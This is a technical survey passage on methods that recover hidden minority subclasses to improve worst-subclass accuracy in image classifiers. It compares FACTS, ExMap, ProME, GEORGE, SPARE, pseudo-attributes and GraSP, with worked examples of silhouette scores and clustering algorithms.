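The amplified network also ranks examples better. Yenamandra and colleagues ranked the training images of each class by the probability of the correct label, which is equivalent to ranking them by loss, and measured how well the minority examples gathered at the bottom. Average precision, where 1 is perfect, rose from 0.14 with ordinary training to 0.31 with amplification. The amplified network scored 0.58 on Waterbirds but only 0.29 on CelebA. The loss component is probably less useful for finding blond men than for finding waterbirds on land, even when the first network is heavily regularized.

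A ranking alone can't separate five minority subclasses, so FACTS adds a clustering stage. It fits a Gaussian mixture with 36 clusters to the validation images of each class, using both the amplified network's scores for all the classes and the embedding from CLIP, a network trained on images and their captions. The CLIP embedding keeps the members of a cluster visually similar. To evaluate the clusters, Yenamandra and colleagues matched each true minority subclass to its best cluster and counted how many of the cluster's ten most typical test images belonged to that subclass.

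| Precision among the top 10 | Waterbirds | CelebA | NICO++ (95%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domino, an earlier method that clusters CLIP embeddings and predictions | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.27 |
| FACTS | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| FACTS with an ordinary network's scores | | | 0.36 |

Ten random images from a class would score about 0.17 on NICO++, since each subclass makes up a sixth of its class in the test set. Picking the best of many clusters raises the score expected by chance, so Domino's 0.27 is a weak result. Replacing the amplified network's scores with an ordinary network's removes most of the gain, so the gain comes mostly from the amplification. Clustering on the scores alone reached 0.58, compared with 0.38 on the CLIP embeddings alone, so the scores matter more.

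Having six classes probably helps. A mammal on grass tends to score high for "bird", and a mammal in water for a class of boats, so the pattern of scores indicates the context. With two classes, an image can be misclassified in only one way, and the scores contain little more than the loss component. This may limit what FACTS can add on tasks like Waterbirds and CelebA, where Domino is already at or near the maximum.

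FACTS needs no subclass labels on its validation data, but Yenamandra and colleagues didn't retrain a network on the clusters it found, so their results don't show how much retraining would raise worst-subclass accuracy. FACTS also assumes a spurious correlate, which U-MNIST lacks.

### Clustering explanation heatmaps

The loss component shows that the network did poorly on an image, but not why. In *ExMap*, Chakraborty, Sletten and Kampffmeyer (2024) tried to recover the reason from heatmaps, which show how much each pixel contributed to a prediction. They argue that embeddings mix features the prediction uses with features it doesn't, while heatmaps contain only the features it uses.

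ExMap computes the heatmaps with layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the network's output score backwards through the layers. Each unit receives a share in proportion to its contribution to the next layer, until the whole score has been divided among the pixels. ExMap then clusters the heatmaps of the validation images. Unlike GEORGE, it clusters all the classes together and afterwards splits each cluster by class label. Chakraborty and colleagues found that this worked better than clustering within each class. Separating the classes before clustering is less necessary for heatmaps, presumably because training doesn't push them apart by class as it does the embeddings.

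For the repair they mostly used deep feature reweighting, which keeps the first network and refits only its last layer, on held-out data balanced across the groups. They ran the same repair on clusters of embeddings, as in GEORGE, and on the true subclass labels. The worst-subclass accuracies, averaged over five runs, are:

| Dataset | Clustered embeddings | Clustered heatmaps | True subclass labels |
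|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 91.7% | 92.5% | 92.1% |
| CelebA | 83.3% | 84.4% | 86.9% |
| Coloured MNIST | 71.7% | 72.5% | 74.2% |
| UrbanCars, background as correlate | 69.1% | 71.4% | 77.5% |
| UrbanCars, nearby object as correlate | 76.9% | 79.2% | 84.7% |

The UrbanCars task is to tell city cars from country cars, and both usually appear with a matching background and a matching object beside them. Heatmaps score higher on every dataset, but by only 0.8 to 2.3 points. On Waterbirds they even score higher than the true labels, which suggests that differences of less than a point mean little. Refitting the last layer on the balanced Waterbirds validation set should also reduce reliance on the spurious correlate however the images are clustered, so the Waterbirds result is a weak test of the clusters. Chakraborty and colleagues describe GEORGE as clustering embeddings reduced with UMAP,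 but Sohoni and colleagues used the loss component on both Waterbirds and CelebA. If the comparison followed that description, it did not test heatmaps against the signal GEORGE originally used on those datasets.

Heatmaps had a much larger effect when two correlates were present. On UrbanCars, with both the background and the object tied to the label, an ERM network's accuracy was 69.0 points below its mean when both were unusual for the car. Clustering embeddings reduced this gap to 63.4 points, clustering heatmaps reduced it to 30.7, and using the true subclass labels reduced it to 14.2. This may be because a heatmap can show which of two regions the network relied on. ExMap uses no true subclass labels in the training or validation data.

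### Distance to class prototypes

Every method described so far takes its signal from a first network after training it. GEORGE then trains a second network on fixed clusters, even though that network's embeddings may be organized quite differently. In *ProME*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) object to this mismatch and take the signal from the network they are still training.

ProME represents each class by a prototype $\mu_c$, the average embedding of its training examples, scaled to length 1. It also scales each example's embedding $\phi(x)$ to length 1. The prototype margin of an example with label $y$ compares its similarity to its own prototype with its similarity to the nearest rival:

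$$s(x; y) = \cos(\phi(x), \mu_y) - \max_{c \ne y} \cos(\phi(x), \mu_c)$$

An example with a low margin looks like a member of another class. With two classes, the margin is another form of the loss component. For class 1 it equals $\phi(x)^\top(\mu_1 - \mu_0)$, which is proportional to the signed distance from a boundary midway between the two prototypes.

ProME's larger change is to split the whole training set into two halves at the median margin instead of searching for clusters. It then trains the network so that one classifier works well on both halves, using invariant risk minimization, which adds a penalty that grows when rescaling the classifier would lower the loss on either half. The approach relies on the correlate being somewhat weaker in one half than in the other, not on the halves matching subclasses. Waterbirds, for example, has about 240 training images with the unusual background,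 so they would make up only 10% of the low-margin half even if all of them fell into it.

ProME then refits the last layer for each saved version of the network and keeps the version with the best worst-subclass accuracy on the validation set. Both steps require true subclass labels for the validation images, which GEORGE, FACTS and ExMap don't need. Wang and colleagues report an average worst-subclass accuracy of 87.0% across their benchmarks, compared with 83.9% for the best earlier method with the same access to labels. They took the earlier methods' results from the original publications, so differences in training setup may account for some of the 3.1 points. In a separate comparison under matched settings, before any refitting of the last layer, margins from the network in training performed better than margins from other sources. That result is more relevant to Wang and colleagues'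 objection to fixed clusters.

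## Choosing the number of clusters

A method that clusters each class must choose the number of clusters, $k$, and can choose too many or too few. ProME avoids this choice by splitting the training set once at the median.

If $k$ is too small, a rare subclass ends up in the same cluster as a common one. For example, if the 1,057 waterbirds on water have an average loss of 0.05 and the 56 waterbirds on land have an average loss of 2, a cluster containing all of them has an average loss of 0.15. That may well be lower than the loss of a cluster of moderately difficult landbirds. Group DRO would then put its weight on the landbirds, and the loss on waterbirds on land would stay high.

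If $k$ is too large, the algorithm splits a class into clusters that don't correspond to real subclasses. Many of these clusters are harmless, since a random half of a subclass has about the same loss as the whole. But a cluster may consist of a few blurred or mislabelled images, and group DRO will then give the most weight to images from which the network can learn little.

### The silhouette score

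GEORGE chooses $k$ with the silhouette score, which the statistician Peter Rousseeuw introduced in 1987. For a single point, let $a$ be its average distance to the other members of its own cluster. Then take its average distance to the members of each other cluster, and let $b$ be the smallest of these averages. The point's score is

$$s = \frac{b - a}{\max(a, b)}$$

A score near 1 means the point is much closer to its own cluster than to any other. A score of 0 means it lies between two clusters, and a negative score means another cluster is closer on average. The score of a clustering is the average score of its points.

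Six points on a line at 0, 1, 4, 5, 8 and 9 form three natural clusters, one for each adjacent pair. With $k=2$, one good solution groups the first four points together. For the point at 4, the three-cluster solution gives $a = 1$. Its average distance is 3.5 to the left pair and 4.5 to the right pair, so $b = 3.5$ and the silhouette is $s = 2.5/3.5 = 0.71$. In the two-cluster solution, $a$ rises to 2.67 and $b$ to 4.5, so $s$ falls to 0.41.

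| Point | Score with $k=2$ | Score with $k=3$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.61 | 0.78 |
| 1 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| 4 | 0.41 | 0.71 |
| 5 | 0.05 | 0.71 |
| 8 | 0.82 | 0.71 |
| 9 | 0.85 | 0.78 |
| Average | 0.56 | 0.74 |

The average is higher for three clusters, which is what most people would choose by eye. If the last pair moves from 8 and 9 to 20 and 21, the averages become 0.87 for two clusters and 0.81 for three, so the first four points now count as a single cluster, although none of them has moved. Splitting them lowers their scores because their nearest other cluster is then a few units away instead of sixteen or more. A very distinct group elsewhere in a class can therefore make the score favour merging two clearly separate subclasses.

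### GEORGE's search

For each class, GEORGE fits a Gaussian mixture with every $k$ from 2 to 10 and keeps the one with the highest average silhouette score. It then uses overclustering to look for small groups that this search missed. Sohoni and colleagues in one place call the average "per-cluster", which would give small and large clusters equal weight. In the six-point example, both ways of averaging select the same $k$.

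The search is slow, mostly because the silhouette score requires the distance between every pair of points. The non-blond class in CelebA has about 138,500 training images, which form about 9.6 billion pairs. Clustering took 17 minutes on CelebA, compared with 177 minutes for training the first network. On U-MNIST, where the network is much smaller, clustering took 6 minutes and training took 9. Sohoni and colleagues say that clustering a random subset of a large dataset usually gives clusters of similar quality.

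The search starts at 2 because the silhouette score is undefined for a single cluster, since computing $b$ requires a second one. GEORGE therefore splits every class, whether or not it has subclasses.

A low score at $k=2$ is not a reliable way to identify classes that should stay whole. If a class is spread evenly along a line with no gaps, cutting it in the middle gives an average score of 0.63, which is higher than the two-cluster score of the six points above. The loss component is a single number and may vary smoothly in this way.

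The effect of an unnecessary split depends on what GEORGE clusters. Two arbitrary halves of a class have similar losses, so group DRO treats them much like the undivided class. But if GEORGE clusters the loss component, one half contains the higher-loss examples, and retraining will emphasize them even if they have nothing else in common.

### Fixed numbers of clusters on U-MNIST

To test how much the choice of $k$ matters, Sohoni and colleagues also ran GEORGE on U-MNIST with the same fixed $k$ for both classes. Each class has five true subclasses, one per digit. The table also includes their results for ERM, the automatic search and oracle group DRO.

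| Clusters per class | Worst-subclass accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (ERM) | 93.9% |
| 2 | 95.0% |
| 5 | 96.3% |
| 10 | 95.9% |
| 25 | 94.4% |
| 100 | 90.8% |
| Chosen by silhouette score | 95.7% |
| True subclass labels | 96.8% |

Fixing the number of clusters at 5 or 10 scored slightly higher than choosing it by automatic search. The differences are small. The 95% confidence interval for the automatic result is ±0.6 points, and there are no intervals for the fixed values. The search gives a reasonable result for a developer who doesn't know that the right number is five.

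The table also shows that performance drops only slightly when the number of clusters is moderately wrong. Using two clusters, 2.5 times too few, lost 1.3 points relative to the best value, and using 25, five times too many, lost 1.9 points. Only 100 clusters per class did worse than ERM. Sohoni and colleagues attribute the decline to fragmented, less meaningful clusters. They report similar trends on the other datasets but give no figures for them. U-MNIST is a fairly easy test because nine of its ten digits are about equally common.

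Very small clusters also make worst-cluster accuracy less reliable, and GEORGE uses this measurement to choose which version of the new network to keep. The U-MNIST validation set has 12,000 images, so 200 clusters contain 60 images each on average. Even if the network's true accuracy were 97% on every cluster, the worst of the 200 would usually score 90% or lower by chance. Sohoni and colleagues make the general point that spurious clusters make the estimate of worst-subclass accuracy too pessimistic and unstable.

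### When the score ranks the wrong embeddings first

GEORGE also uses the silhouette score to choose between representations of the data, which can lead to a bad choice. Sohoni and colleagues tried replacing the first network's embeddings (the ERM embeddings) with those of BiT, the pretrained image network mentioned earlier. This raised worst-subclass accuracy on CelebA by more than 30 points. But on CelebA, as on the other datasets, the BiT clusters had much lower silhouette scores than the ERM clusters, so the automatic rule would have kept the ERM embeddings.

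Sohoni and colleagues call this surprising and don't explain it. One likely reason is that the score depends heavily on the number of dimensions. They clustered the full 2,048-dimensional BiT vectors, but only one dimension of the ERM embeddings on CelebA. In the earlier example of two Gaussian clouds in 2,048 dimensions, the silhouette score is only about 0.003, because the typical distance is 64.0 within a cloud and 64.2 between clouds. Projecting the clouds onto the line through their centres raises the score to about 0.76, even though each cluster contains the same points. The effect on real BiT embeddings would be smaller but in the same direction.

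The score ranked the ERM embeddings first on all four datasets, and they gave better results than BiT on three of them. So a developer can't simply reverse the ranking or always use the pretrained embeddings. Sohoni and colleagues suggest choosing with a small validation set that has subclass labels, if one is available.

### Eight clusters everywhere, with weights that depend on size

Seo, Lee and Han (2021), in *Unsupervised Learning of Debiased Representations with Pseudo-Attributes*, use $k=8$ clusters per class in all their experiments, without searching for the best value. They train a ResNet-18 with the ordinary loss for 100 epochs, then run k-means on its embeddings within each class. They call the clusters pseudo-attributes because each should correspond to an unrecorded attribute, such as the sex of the person in a photograph.

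Their second departure from GEORGE is in the retraining. Instead of minimizing the largest cluster loss, they minimize a weighted average over all examples, in which every member of cluster $k$ has the weight

$$\omega_k = \frac{1}{N_k} \times (\text{average loss over cluster } k)$$

Here $N_k$ is the number of examples in the cluster. The loss is that of the new network, so the weights change during training. To smooth these changes, the new weight at each step is 70% of the old one plus 30% of the value from the formula. The weights are rescaled to add up to 1 within each batch of 256 images.

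Suppose one cluster has 8,000 images and an average loss of 0.1, and another has 200 images and an average loss of 0.8. Each image in the small cluster then has 320 times the weight of an image in the large one. The weights of a cluster's images add up to its average loss, whatever the cluster's size.

Seo and colleagues tested the two factors separately on CelebA's hair-colour task:

| Weight depends on | Mean accuracy over the four subclasses | Worst-subclass accuracy |
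|---|---|---|
| Nothing (ERM) | 80.4% | 41.0% |
| Loss only | 83.9% | 57.4% |
| Size only | 89.1% | 76.6% |
| Both | 90.2% | 82.5% |

The size factor accounts for most of the total gain. Weighting by loss alone, which Seo and colleagues note is the variant closest to GEORGE, achieves less than half of it.

Part of the gain from weighting clusters by size comes from correcting class imbalance, not from recovering hidden subclasses. Only 15% of the training images in CelebA are blond, so weighting small clusters more heavily also gives more weight to the blond class. Seo and colleagues ran a control that weights examples only by the size of their class, and it reached 53.6% on this task. They also averaged worst-subclass accuracy over 26 tasks, each with a different CelebA attribute as the label. ERM scored 36.8%, GEORGE 50.4%, class weighting 58.0%, pseudo-attributes 67.8% and oracle group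 DRO 68.0%. Class weighting therefore beat GEORGE on average without any clustering. The comparison relies on Seo and colleagues' own runs of GEORGE, which were unstable on hair colour (65.5%, with a standard deviation of 15.5 points over three runs).

On Waterbirds the method improved less, from 62.4% with ERM to 71.4%, compared with 80.8% for oracle group DRO.

Eight clusters is four times the number of subclasses per class in CelebA, but the result hardly depends on the number of clusters. Seo and colleagues varied this number for several target attributes and found that accuracy was stable over a wide range and stopped improving at 4. However, they measured mean accuracy over subclasses, which can hide changes in accuracy on the worst subclass.

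The weighting probably contributes to this stability. Under group DRO, one small cluster of unlearnable images can take most of the weight while its loss stays highest. Under Seo and colleagues' formula, the cluster's total weight equals its average loss, and the other clusters keep their own weights. Splitting a subclass does change the balance, because four pieces with the same average loss have four times the total weight of one. But no single piece can dominate training unless its average loss far exceeds the others' combined.

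The results with a fixed number of clusters also give some evidence about classes that don't need splitting. For six further attributes, such as smiling, ERM had little or no bias related to sex. Pseudo-attributes still clustered every class, but the unnecessary clusters did no harm here, with worst-subclass accuracy averaging 84.1%, compared with 81.0% for ERM.

Using more clusters than there are labelled subclasses may even help when there are several hidden attributes. Seo and colleagues scored the hair-colour task on groups defined by sex alone, and by sex together with each of seven other attributes. Over these eight settings, a single network trained with pseudo-attributes averaged 90.8% mean accuracy, while group DRO averaged 87.8%, even though it used a separate network trained on the true groups for each setting.

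### Clustering in the first epochs

*Identifying Spurious Biases Early in Training through the Lens of Simplicity Bias* (Yang, Dziugaite and colleagues, 2023) also uses the silhouette score to choose $k$, but clusters much earlier in training. Its method, SPARE ("separate early and resample"), trains a network for one or two epochs, then clusters each class by the network's output scores.

The reason for stopping early is a theorem about a wide network with one hidden layer. At the start of training such a network behaves almost like a linear model, and the effect of a spurious feature on its output grows steadily. After $t$ steps, the feature $s$ has pushed the output toward class $c$ by an amount proportional to

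$$t\,\lVert v_s \rVert^2\,\frac{n_{c,s} - n_{c',s}}{n}$$

where $\lVert v_s \rVert$ is the strength of the feature, $n_{c,s}$ is the number of examples of class $c$ that have it, and $n_{c',s}$ is the number in the other class. In Waterbirds, 3,498 landbirds and 56 waterbirds have a land background, so the last factor is 0.72 in favour of landbird. For a water background it is 0.18 in favour of waterbird. If the two backgrounds are equally strong features, the land background has about four times the effect. The outputs for waterbirds on land and on water therefore move apart from the first steps. With more than two classes, minority subclasses also separate from one another if each has a spurious feature that is common in a different class.

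For retraining, SPARE draws examples from each class at random, giving each member of a cluster of size $N$ a probability proportional to $(1/N)^\lambda$. With $\lambda = 0$ the sampling is uniform, and with $\lambda = 1$ every cluster in the class supplies the same number of examples on average. With $\lambda = 2$, if a class had one cluster of 56 examples and one of 1,057, the smaller cluster would supply 95% of the examples drawn. Yang, Dziugaite and colleagues also set $\lambda$ from the average silhouette score, so an error in the score affects both the clusters and how strongly SPARE rebalances them.

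On Waterbirds, SPARE reached a worst-subclass accuracy of 91.6%, compared with 76.2% for GEORGE. Group DRO on SPARE's clusters reached 87.6%, so better clusters account for about 11 of the 15 points gained and SPARE's sampling scheme for the other 4.

SPARE's advantage was largest where a class has more than one hidden attribute. On UrbanCars, with both correlates present, it scored 76.9%, compared with 35.2% for GEORGE. Just Train Twice, which divides the training set only into errors and non-errors, scored 55.8%. Yang, Dziugaite and colleagues found that Just Train Twice misclassified many minority examples as majority ones, so it had to weight the remaining few very heavily. This reduced reliance on one correlate but increased reliance on the other, which shows that using too few groups can do harm beyond missing a subclass.

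The comparison with GEORGE is uneven. For the benchmark results, SPARE chooses its stopping epoch by how well the clusters recover the true subclasses on a labelled validation set, while GEORGE uses no such labels. This choice covers only the first one or two epochs, but the labels still influence the clusters.

A test without validation labels used nine broad classes from ImageNet. Yang, Dziugaite and colleagues inspected the clusters from epochs 2, 4, 6 and 8 and found that one of the two insect clusters consisted of insects on green leaves. Frogs photographed on leaves were often misclassified as insects. The researchers then labelled the backgrounds by hand and found that accuracy on the worst group, frogs on leaves, was 92.3% for SPARE and 80.8% for both ERM and GEORGE. The percentages for this group are all consistent with a test set of 26 images, in which case SPARE classified three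 more images correctly than ERM or GEORGE.

### Splitting until a test fails

The methods above choose $k$ from distances or fix it in advance. Garg, Aïvodji and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification*, instead split classes by whether the network classifies each example correctly. Their neural classification trees start with one node per class, and the network trains for only one to three epochs. Each training example then moves to an "easy" node if it was classified correctly and to a "hard" node otherwise. The network continues training with these nodes as its labels, and a second round of splitting can follow, giving at most four end nodes (leaves) per class. Without separate retraining, the network predicts a leaf for each new image, and the leaf determines the class.

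This is sorting by correctness again, so it works only if the first network depends strongly on a spurious feature. Let $\rho$ be the share of examples in which the feature agrees with the label, and let $\varepsilon$ be the share of each group for which the network's prediction does not follow the feature. The share of minority examples among the errors is then

$$\frac{(1-\varepsilon)(1-\rho)}{\varepsilon\rho + (1-\varepsilon)(1-\rho)}$$

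Garg and colleagues give the example of Waterbirds, with $\rho = 0.95$ and $\varepsilon = 0.02$, where 72% of the errors come from minority subclasses. The formula is sensitive to $\varepsilon$, and at $\varepsilon = 0.1$ the share falls to 32%, although the network still follows the background 90% of the time.

Two rules limit the number of leaves. The first merges a hard node with fewer than 20 training examples into its easy sibling. A class in which the network makes hardly any mistakes can therefore stay whole, which the silhouette search does not allow.

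The other rule decides whether to keep a second round of splitting. It groups the validation images by the first-round node that their predicted leaf came from, and takes the lowest accuracy of any group. Using first-round nodes keeps the groups large. Because the predicted leaf determines the predicted class, a group's accuracy is the share of its images that truly belong to that class. This can differ from worst-subclass accuracy, which is the share of a subclass's members that the network classifies correctly.

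If $p^\star$ is the best value so far and $n$ is the number of validation images in the worst group, the deeper tree passes when its own value is at least

$$p^\star - 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p^\star(1-p^\star)}{n}}$$

The subtracted term is a tolerance for sampling noise. Garg and colleagues call it a Wilson tolerance, but it is the simpler normal approximation. On Waterbirds, the value averaged 0.82 with two leaves per class and 0.79 with four. With 100 images in the worst group, the tolerance would be 7.5 points, so a drop of 3 points would not stop the tree from growing. If a deeper tree fails the test, the method returns to the depth with the highest value.

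The table compares the rule with fixed depths and shows how closely the label-free value followed true worst-subclass accuracy during training. The last column gives their rank correlation, where 1 means both measures order the saved versions of the network identically.

| Dataset | Two leaves per class | Four leaves per class | Depth chosen by the rule | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 87.8% | 86.8% | 88.0% | 0.87 |
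| CelebA | 86.1% | 82.0% | 86.1% | 0.92 |
| U-MNIST | 94.4% | 93.0% | 93.7% | 0.43 |
| Coloured MNIST | 72.3% | 71.9% | 72.9% | 0.90 |

All accuracies are averages over five runs. On each of these datasets, the rule's accuracy was within 0.7 points of that of a fixed two leaves per class, so here too an automatic choice did about as well as a sensible fixed one. The chosen depth also varied between runs of the same experiment. On Waterbirds, three runs kept two leaves and two kept four, while on U-MNIST, two runs kept two leaves and three kept four.

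The rank correlation is weakest on U-MNIST, which has no spurious correlate. Garg and colleagues explain that the first network already classifies many of the rare 8s correctly, so these go to the easy node with the other digits. The hard node therefore doesn't correspond to the rare subclass, and its accuracy is a poor measure of the network's accuracy on 8s.

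## Which clustering algorithm, and how small clusters are found

Even with the right number of clusters, an algorithm can fail to give a rare subclass its own cluster if it puts the boundaries in the wrong place. Sohoni and colleagues tried the two most common algorithms, k-means and Gaussian mixture models, in their plain form. They inspected the results by eye and found that the algorithms often missed small clusters, even well-separated ones.

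### K-means

K-means starts with $k$ centres, often examples picked at random, and repeats two steps. It assigns each example to the nearest centre, then moves each centre to the mean of its examples. It stops when the assignments no longer change. Neither step can increase the sum of squared distances

$$\sum_{j=1}^{k} \sum_{i \in S_j} \lVert h_i - m_j \rVert^2$$

where $S_j$ is the set of examples in cluster $j$ and $m_j$ is its centre. Every example counts equally in this sum, so a small group has little influence on it. The boundary between two clusters also lies halfway between their centres, whatever their sizes.

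Suppose the 1,057 waterbirds on water form a round Gaussian cloud with a standard deviation of 1, and the 56 waterbirds on land form another whose centre is 4 units away, so the clouds barely overlap. Suppose also that k-means has the correct $k=2$ and starts from the true centres. About 24 waterbirds on water lie past the halfway point, so they join the small cluster and pull its centre toward the large cloud. This shifts the boundary the same way, and more images join the small cluster. The process repeats until that cluster has about 340 images, of which only 56 are waterbirds on land. If the average loss is 2 for waterbirds on land and 0.05 for those on water, as in the earlier example, this cluster's average loss is 0.37. If the clouds are 6 units apart, k-means separates them almost perfectly.

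K-means splits the large cloud because dividing a thousand images reduces squared distance more than isolating 56. Scikit-learn's *Clustering* user guide lists even cluster sizes as a use case for bisecting k-means, a variant that splits one cluster at a time, but rare subclasses make cluster sizes uneven.

### Gaussian mixtures

A Gaussian mixture model treats the data as draws from $k$ Gaussian clouds. Cloud $j$ has a mean $\mu_j$, a covariance matrix $\Sigma_j$ that describes its shape, and a weight $\pi_j$, which is its share of the examples. The usual fitting procedure, expectation–maximization, also alternates between two steps. It computes the probability that example $i$ came from cloud $j$,

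$$r_{ij} = \frac{\pi_j\, \mathcal{N}(h_i;\, \mu_j, \Sigma_j)}{\sum_{l=1}^{k} \pi_l\, \mathcal{N}(h_i;\, \mu_l, \Sigma_l)}$$

where $\mathcal{N}$ is the Gaussian density. It then re-estimates each cloud's mean, covariance and weight from all the examples, counting example $i$ in proportion to $r_{ij}$. After the last step, GEORGE assigns each example to a single cluster.

The weights and covariances let a mixture describe clusters of different sizes. With the correct values for the two clouds of waterbirds, the boundary lies 2.7 units from the large cloud's centre instead of 2. The small cluster then contains about 50 of the 56 waterbirds on land and about three on water.

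However, the fitting procedure may not find those values, because it can stop at a local optimum. If it starts from two random waterbirds, there is a 90% chance that both are on water, and it may then use both Gaussians to describe the large cloud. Real clouds also aren't exactly Gaussian. If the large cloud is curved or skewed, a second Gaussian may improve the fit more by following the shape of its 1,057 images than by describing the other 56. A single broad Gaussian can also cover both groups. GEORGE chooses $k$ by silhouette score, which does little to correct this because it averages over all the examples, and the 56 images make up only 5% of the class.

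Sohoni and colleagues compared k-means, Gaussian mixtures and other clustering algorithms by silhouette score, and chose Gaussian mixtures because they scored best most often. Mixtures also match the Gaussian distributions in their theory. The paper doesn't report the scores, and a high silhouette score is weak evidence that an algorithm finds rare subclasses, since the worse embeddings scored higher on CelebA.

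For the 2,048-dimensional BiT embeddings, they used k-means, citing the high dimensionality. On the handwritten digits, the clusters of BiT embeddings never isolated the rare 8s. This doesn't show that k-means was at fault, because both the embeddings and the algorithm had changed.

### Overclustering

GEORGE tries to recover the missed groups by splitting its clusters further. Simply raising $k$ for the whole class would also create spurious clusters, so it tests each new piece before keeping it:

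1. It takes the clustering with the best silhouette score and splits each cluster into five parts.
2. For each part, it compares the silhouette score of the part's points after the split with the score of the same points before it.
3. If the score has risen and the part has at least a minimum number of points, the part becomes a new cluster.
4. All the other points stay in the original cluster.

Suppose a cluster has 100 images, and the nearest other cluster is at an average distance of 8. Ten of the images form a tight group, with an average distance of 1 from one another and 5 from the other 90. An arbitrary slice of 20 ordinary images has an average distance of 3 from one another and 4 from the other 80. The tight group is 4.5 from its nearest neighbouring part, and the slice is 3.5 from its nearest neighbouring part.

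| Part | Score before the split | Score after the split | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tight group of 10 | 0.42 | 0.78 | Becomes a new cluster |
| Slice of 20 | 0.52 | 0.14 | Returns to the original cluster |

The slice fails because its own members are hardly closer to one another than to the images on the other side of the cut.

The test can also reject a real group. If the nearest other cluster is at a distance of 30 instead of 8, the tight group's score before the split rises to 0.85, while its score after the split stays at 0.78. The group then returns to the original cluster, even though the group itself is the same. For the same reason, the silhouette score can be higher when two distinct subclasses are merged if a third is far away. The procedure also fails if the five-way split scatters the rare images among several parts, because there is then no rare group to test.

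The minimum cluster size keeps out tiny clusters. The paper describes it as small but gives no value. Sohoni and colleagues published their code with configuration files for the experiments, which is a good starting point for reproducing the clusters.

GEORGE skips overclustering when it clusters a single number, because there it "tends to create strange within-interval splits". Clusters on a line are normally intervals, but if GEORGE made the middle of an interval a new cluster, the original cluster would be left in two separate pieces. With the loss component, the new cluster would contain images of medium difficulty, and the easiest and hardest images would share the other. The easy images would then lower the average loss that group DRO uses, masking the high loss of the hard images.

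### The evidence for the procedure

Sohoni and colleagues write that their clustering approach "significantly improves performance over 'vanilla' clustering", but give no figures for this comparison. They chose the factor of five by looking at the clusters, without using the true subclass labels. They report no results for other factors, minimum sizes or clustering algorithms on the same embeddings.

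A NeurIPS 2020 reviewer of the paper by Sohoni and colleagues called the clustering step "somewhat intricate" and found it unclear how the procedure was developed or how well GEORGE would tolerate changes to it. The reviewer was satisfied with the response and still favoured acceptance. The current version of the paper answers part of the objection with runs at fixed $k$, but these don't isolate the effect of overclustering.

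The main results don't isolate the effect of overclustering either. GEORGE made its largest gains on Waterbirds and CelebA, where it clusters the loss component and so doesn't overcluster. On the skin lesions it did not improve on ERM. That leaves the handwritten digits, where the full procedure scored 1.8 points above ERM. But a fixed five clusters per class did slightly better than the automatic procedure, and Sohoni and colleagues don't say whether they also overclustered in the runs with fixed $k$. Overclustering may still help with several hidden attributes or much smaller subclasses, but these four datasets barely test that.

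Overclustering adds little computation. For a task with two classes, GEORGE computes 20 clusterings, 18 in the search over $k$ and one per class for overclustering.

### Clustering gradients with DBSCAN

K-means and Gaussian mixtures assign every example to a cluster, including corrupted and mislabelled images. *Outlier-Robust Group Inference via Gradient Space Clustering* (Zeng, Greenewald and colleagues, 2022) proposes GraSP ("gradient space partitioning"), a method that can leave such examples out. It uses a different algorithm and clusters gradients instead of embeddings.

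The algorithm is DBSCAN, which Ester and colleagues introduced in 1996. It finds dense regions of examples using two settings, a distance $\varepsilon$ and a count $m$. An example is a core example if at least $m$ others lie within $\varepsilon$ of it. DBSCAN starts a cluster at any core example and repeatedly adds core examples within $\varepsilon$ of those already in the cluster until there are no more to add. It then adds any unassigned examples within $\varepsilon$ of the cluster's core examples, and starts a new cluster from a core example that isn't yet in one. Examples that end up in no cluster are outliers.

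DBSCAN doesn't need the number of clusters in advance, and a small dense group can form its own cluster even next to a much larger one. But the settings can still exclude a rare subclass. If $m$ is 70, the 56 waterbirds on land can't form a cluster by themselves, because none of them has 70 others of its kind nearby. DBSCAN would either discard them or attach them to another group.

GraSP represents each example by the gradient of its loss with respect to the model's parameters, which describes how the parameters would have to change to fit that example better. For logistic regression with two classes, labelled 0 and 1, the gradient is

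$$f_i = \left(p_i - y_i\right)\begin{bmatrix} x_i \\ 1 \end{bmatrix}$$

where $x_i$ is the example's feature vector and $p_i$ is the predicted probability of class 1. The gradient is the feature vector, with an extra 1 at the end, multiplied by the prediction error. Examples that the model classifies confidently and correctly have errors near 0, so their gradients shrink toward the origin. The gradients of badly misclassified examples keep almost their full length. A gradient therefore combines the two kinds of information that GEORGE can cluster, the embedding and the size of the error.

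Zeng and colleagues illustrate the benefit with synthetic data in two dimensions. One class has four common clouds centred at $(1,5)$, $(1,3)$, $(1,2)$ and $(1,1)$, and a rare cloud at $(0,4)$. The other class is the same, but with 0 and 1 swapped in the first coordinate. Each cloud has 100 points, so the rare subclass is 20% of its class. If k-means splits a class's five clouds into two clusters, the best solution groups the rare cloud with the one at $(1,5)$, because the common clouds are so spread out.

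Logistic regression does best on these data by relying on the first coordinate alone, which predicts the label for 80% of the points. Its error is then about 0.2 on the common clouds and 0.8 on the rare one, which gives these gradients:

| Cloud | Centre | Error | Gradient at the centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common | $(1, 5)$ | 0.2 | $(0.2,\ 1.0,\ 0.2)$ |
| Common | $(1, 3)$ | 0.2 | $(0.2,\ 0.6,\ 0.2)$ |
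| Common | $(1, 2)$ | 0.2 | $(0.2,\ 0.4,\ 0.2)$ |
| Common | $(1, 1)$ | 0.2 | $(0.2,\ 0.2,\ 0.2)$ |
| Rare | $(0, 4)$ | 0.8 | $(0,\ 3.2,\ 0.8)$ |

Before the change, the four common clouds spanned a distance of 4, and the rare cloud was only 1.4 from its nearest neighbours. Now the common clouds lie within 0.8 of one another, and the rare cloud is 2.3 from the nearest of them.

GraSP usually measures the distance between two gradients by the angle between them, after subtracting the class's mean gradient from both. Examples with large errors have more influence on this mean, so it lies between the common and rare groups, which are in roughly opposite directions from it. The mean of the original features instead lies among the clouds of common examples, so those clouds are in different directions from it.

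The gradient also helps distinguish outliers from rare images, which isn't possible from the loss alone. Zeng and colleagues expect members of a rare subclass to have gradients that point in a similar direction, while the gradients of outliers point in different directions. DBSCAN should then leave the outliers outside any cluster, and GraSP discards them before running group DRO on the clusters.

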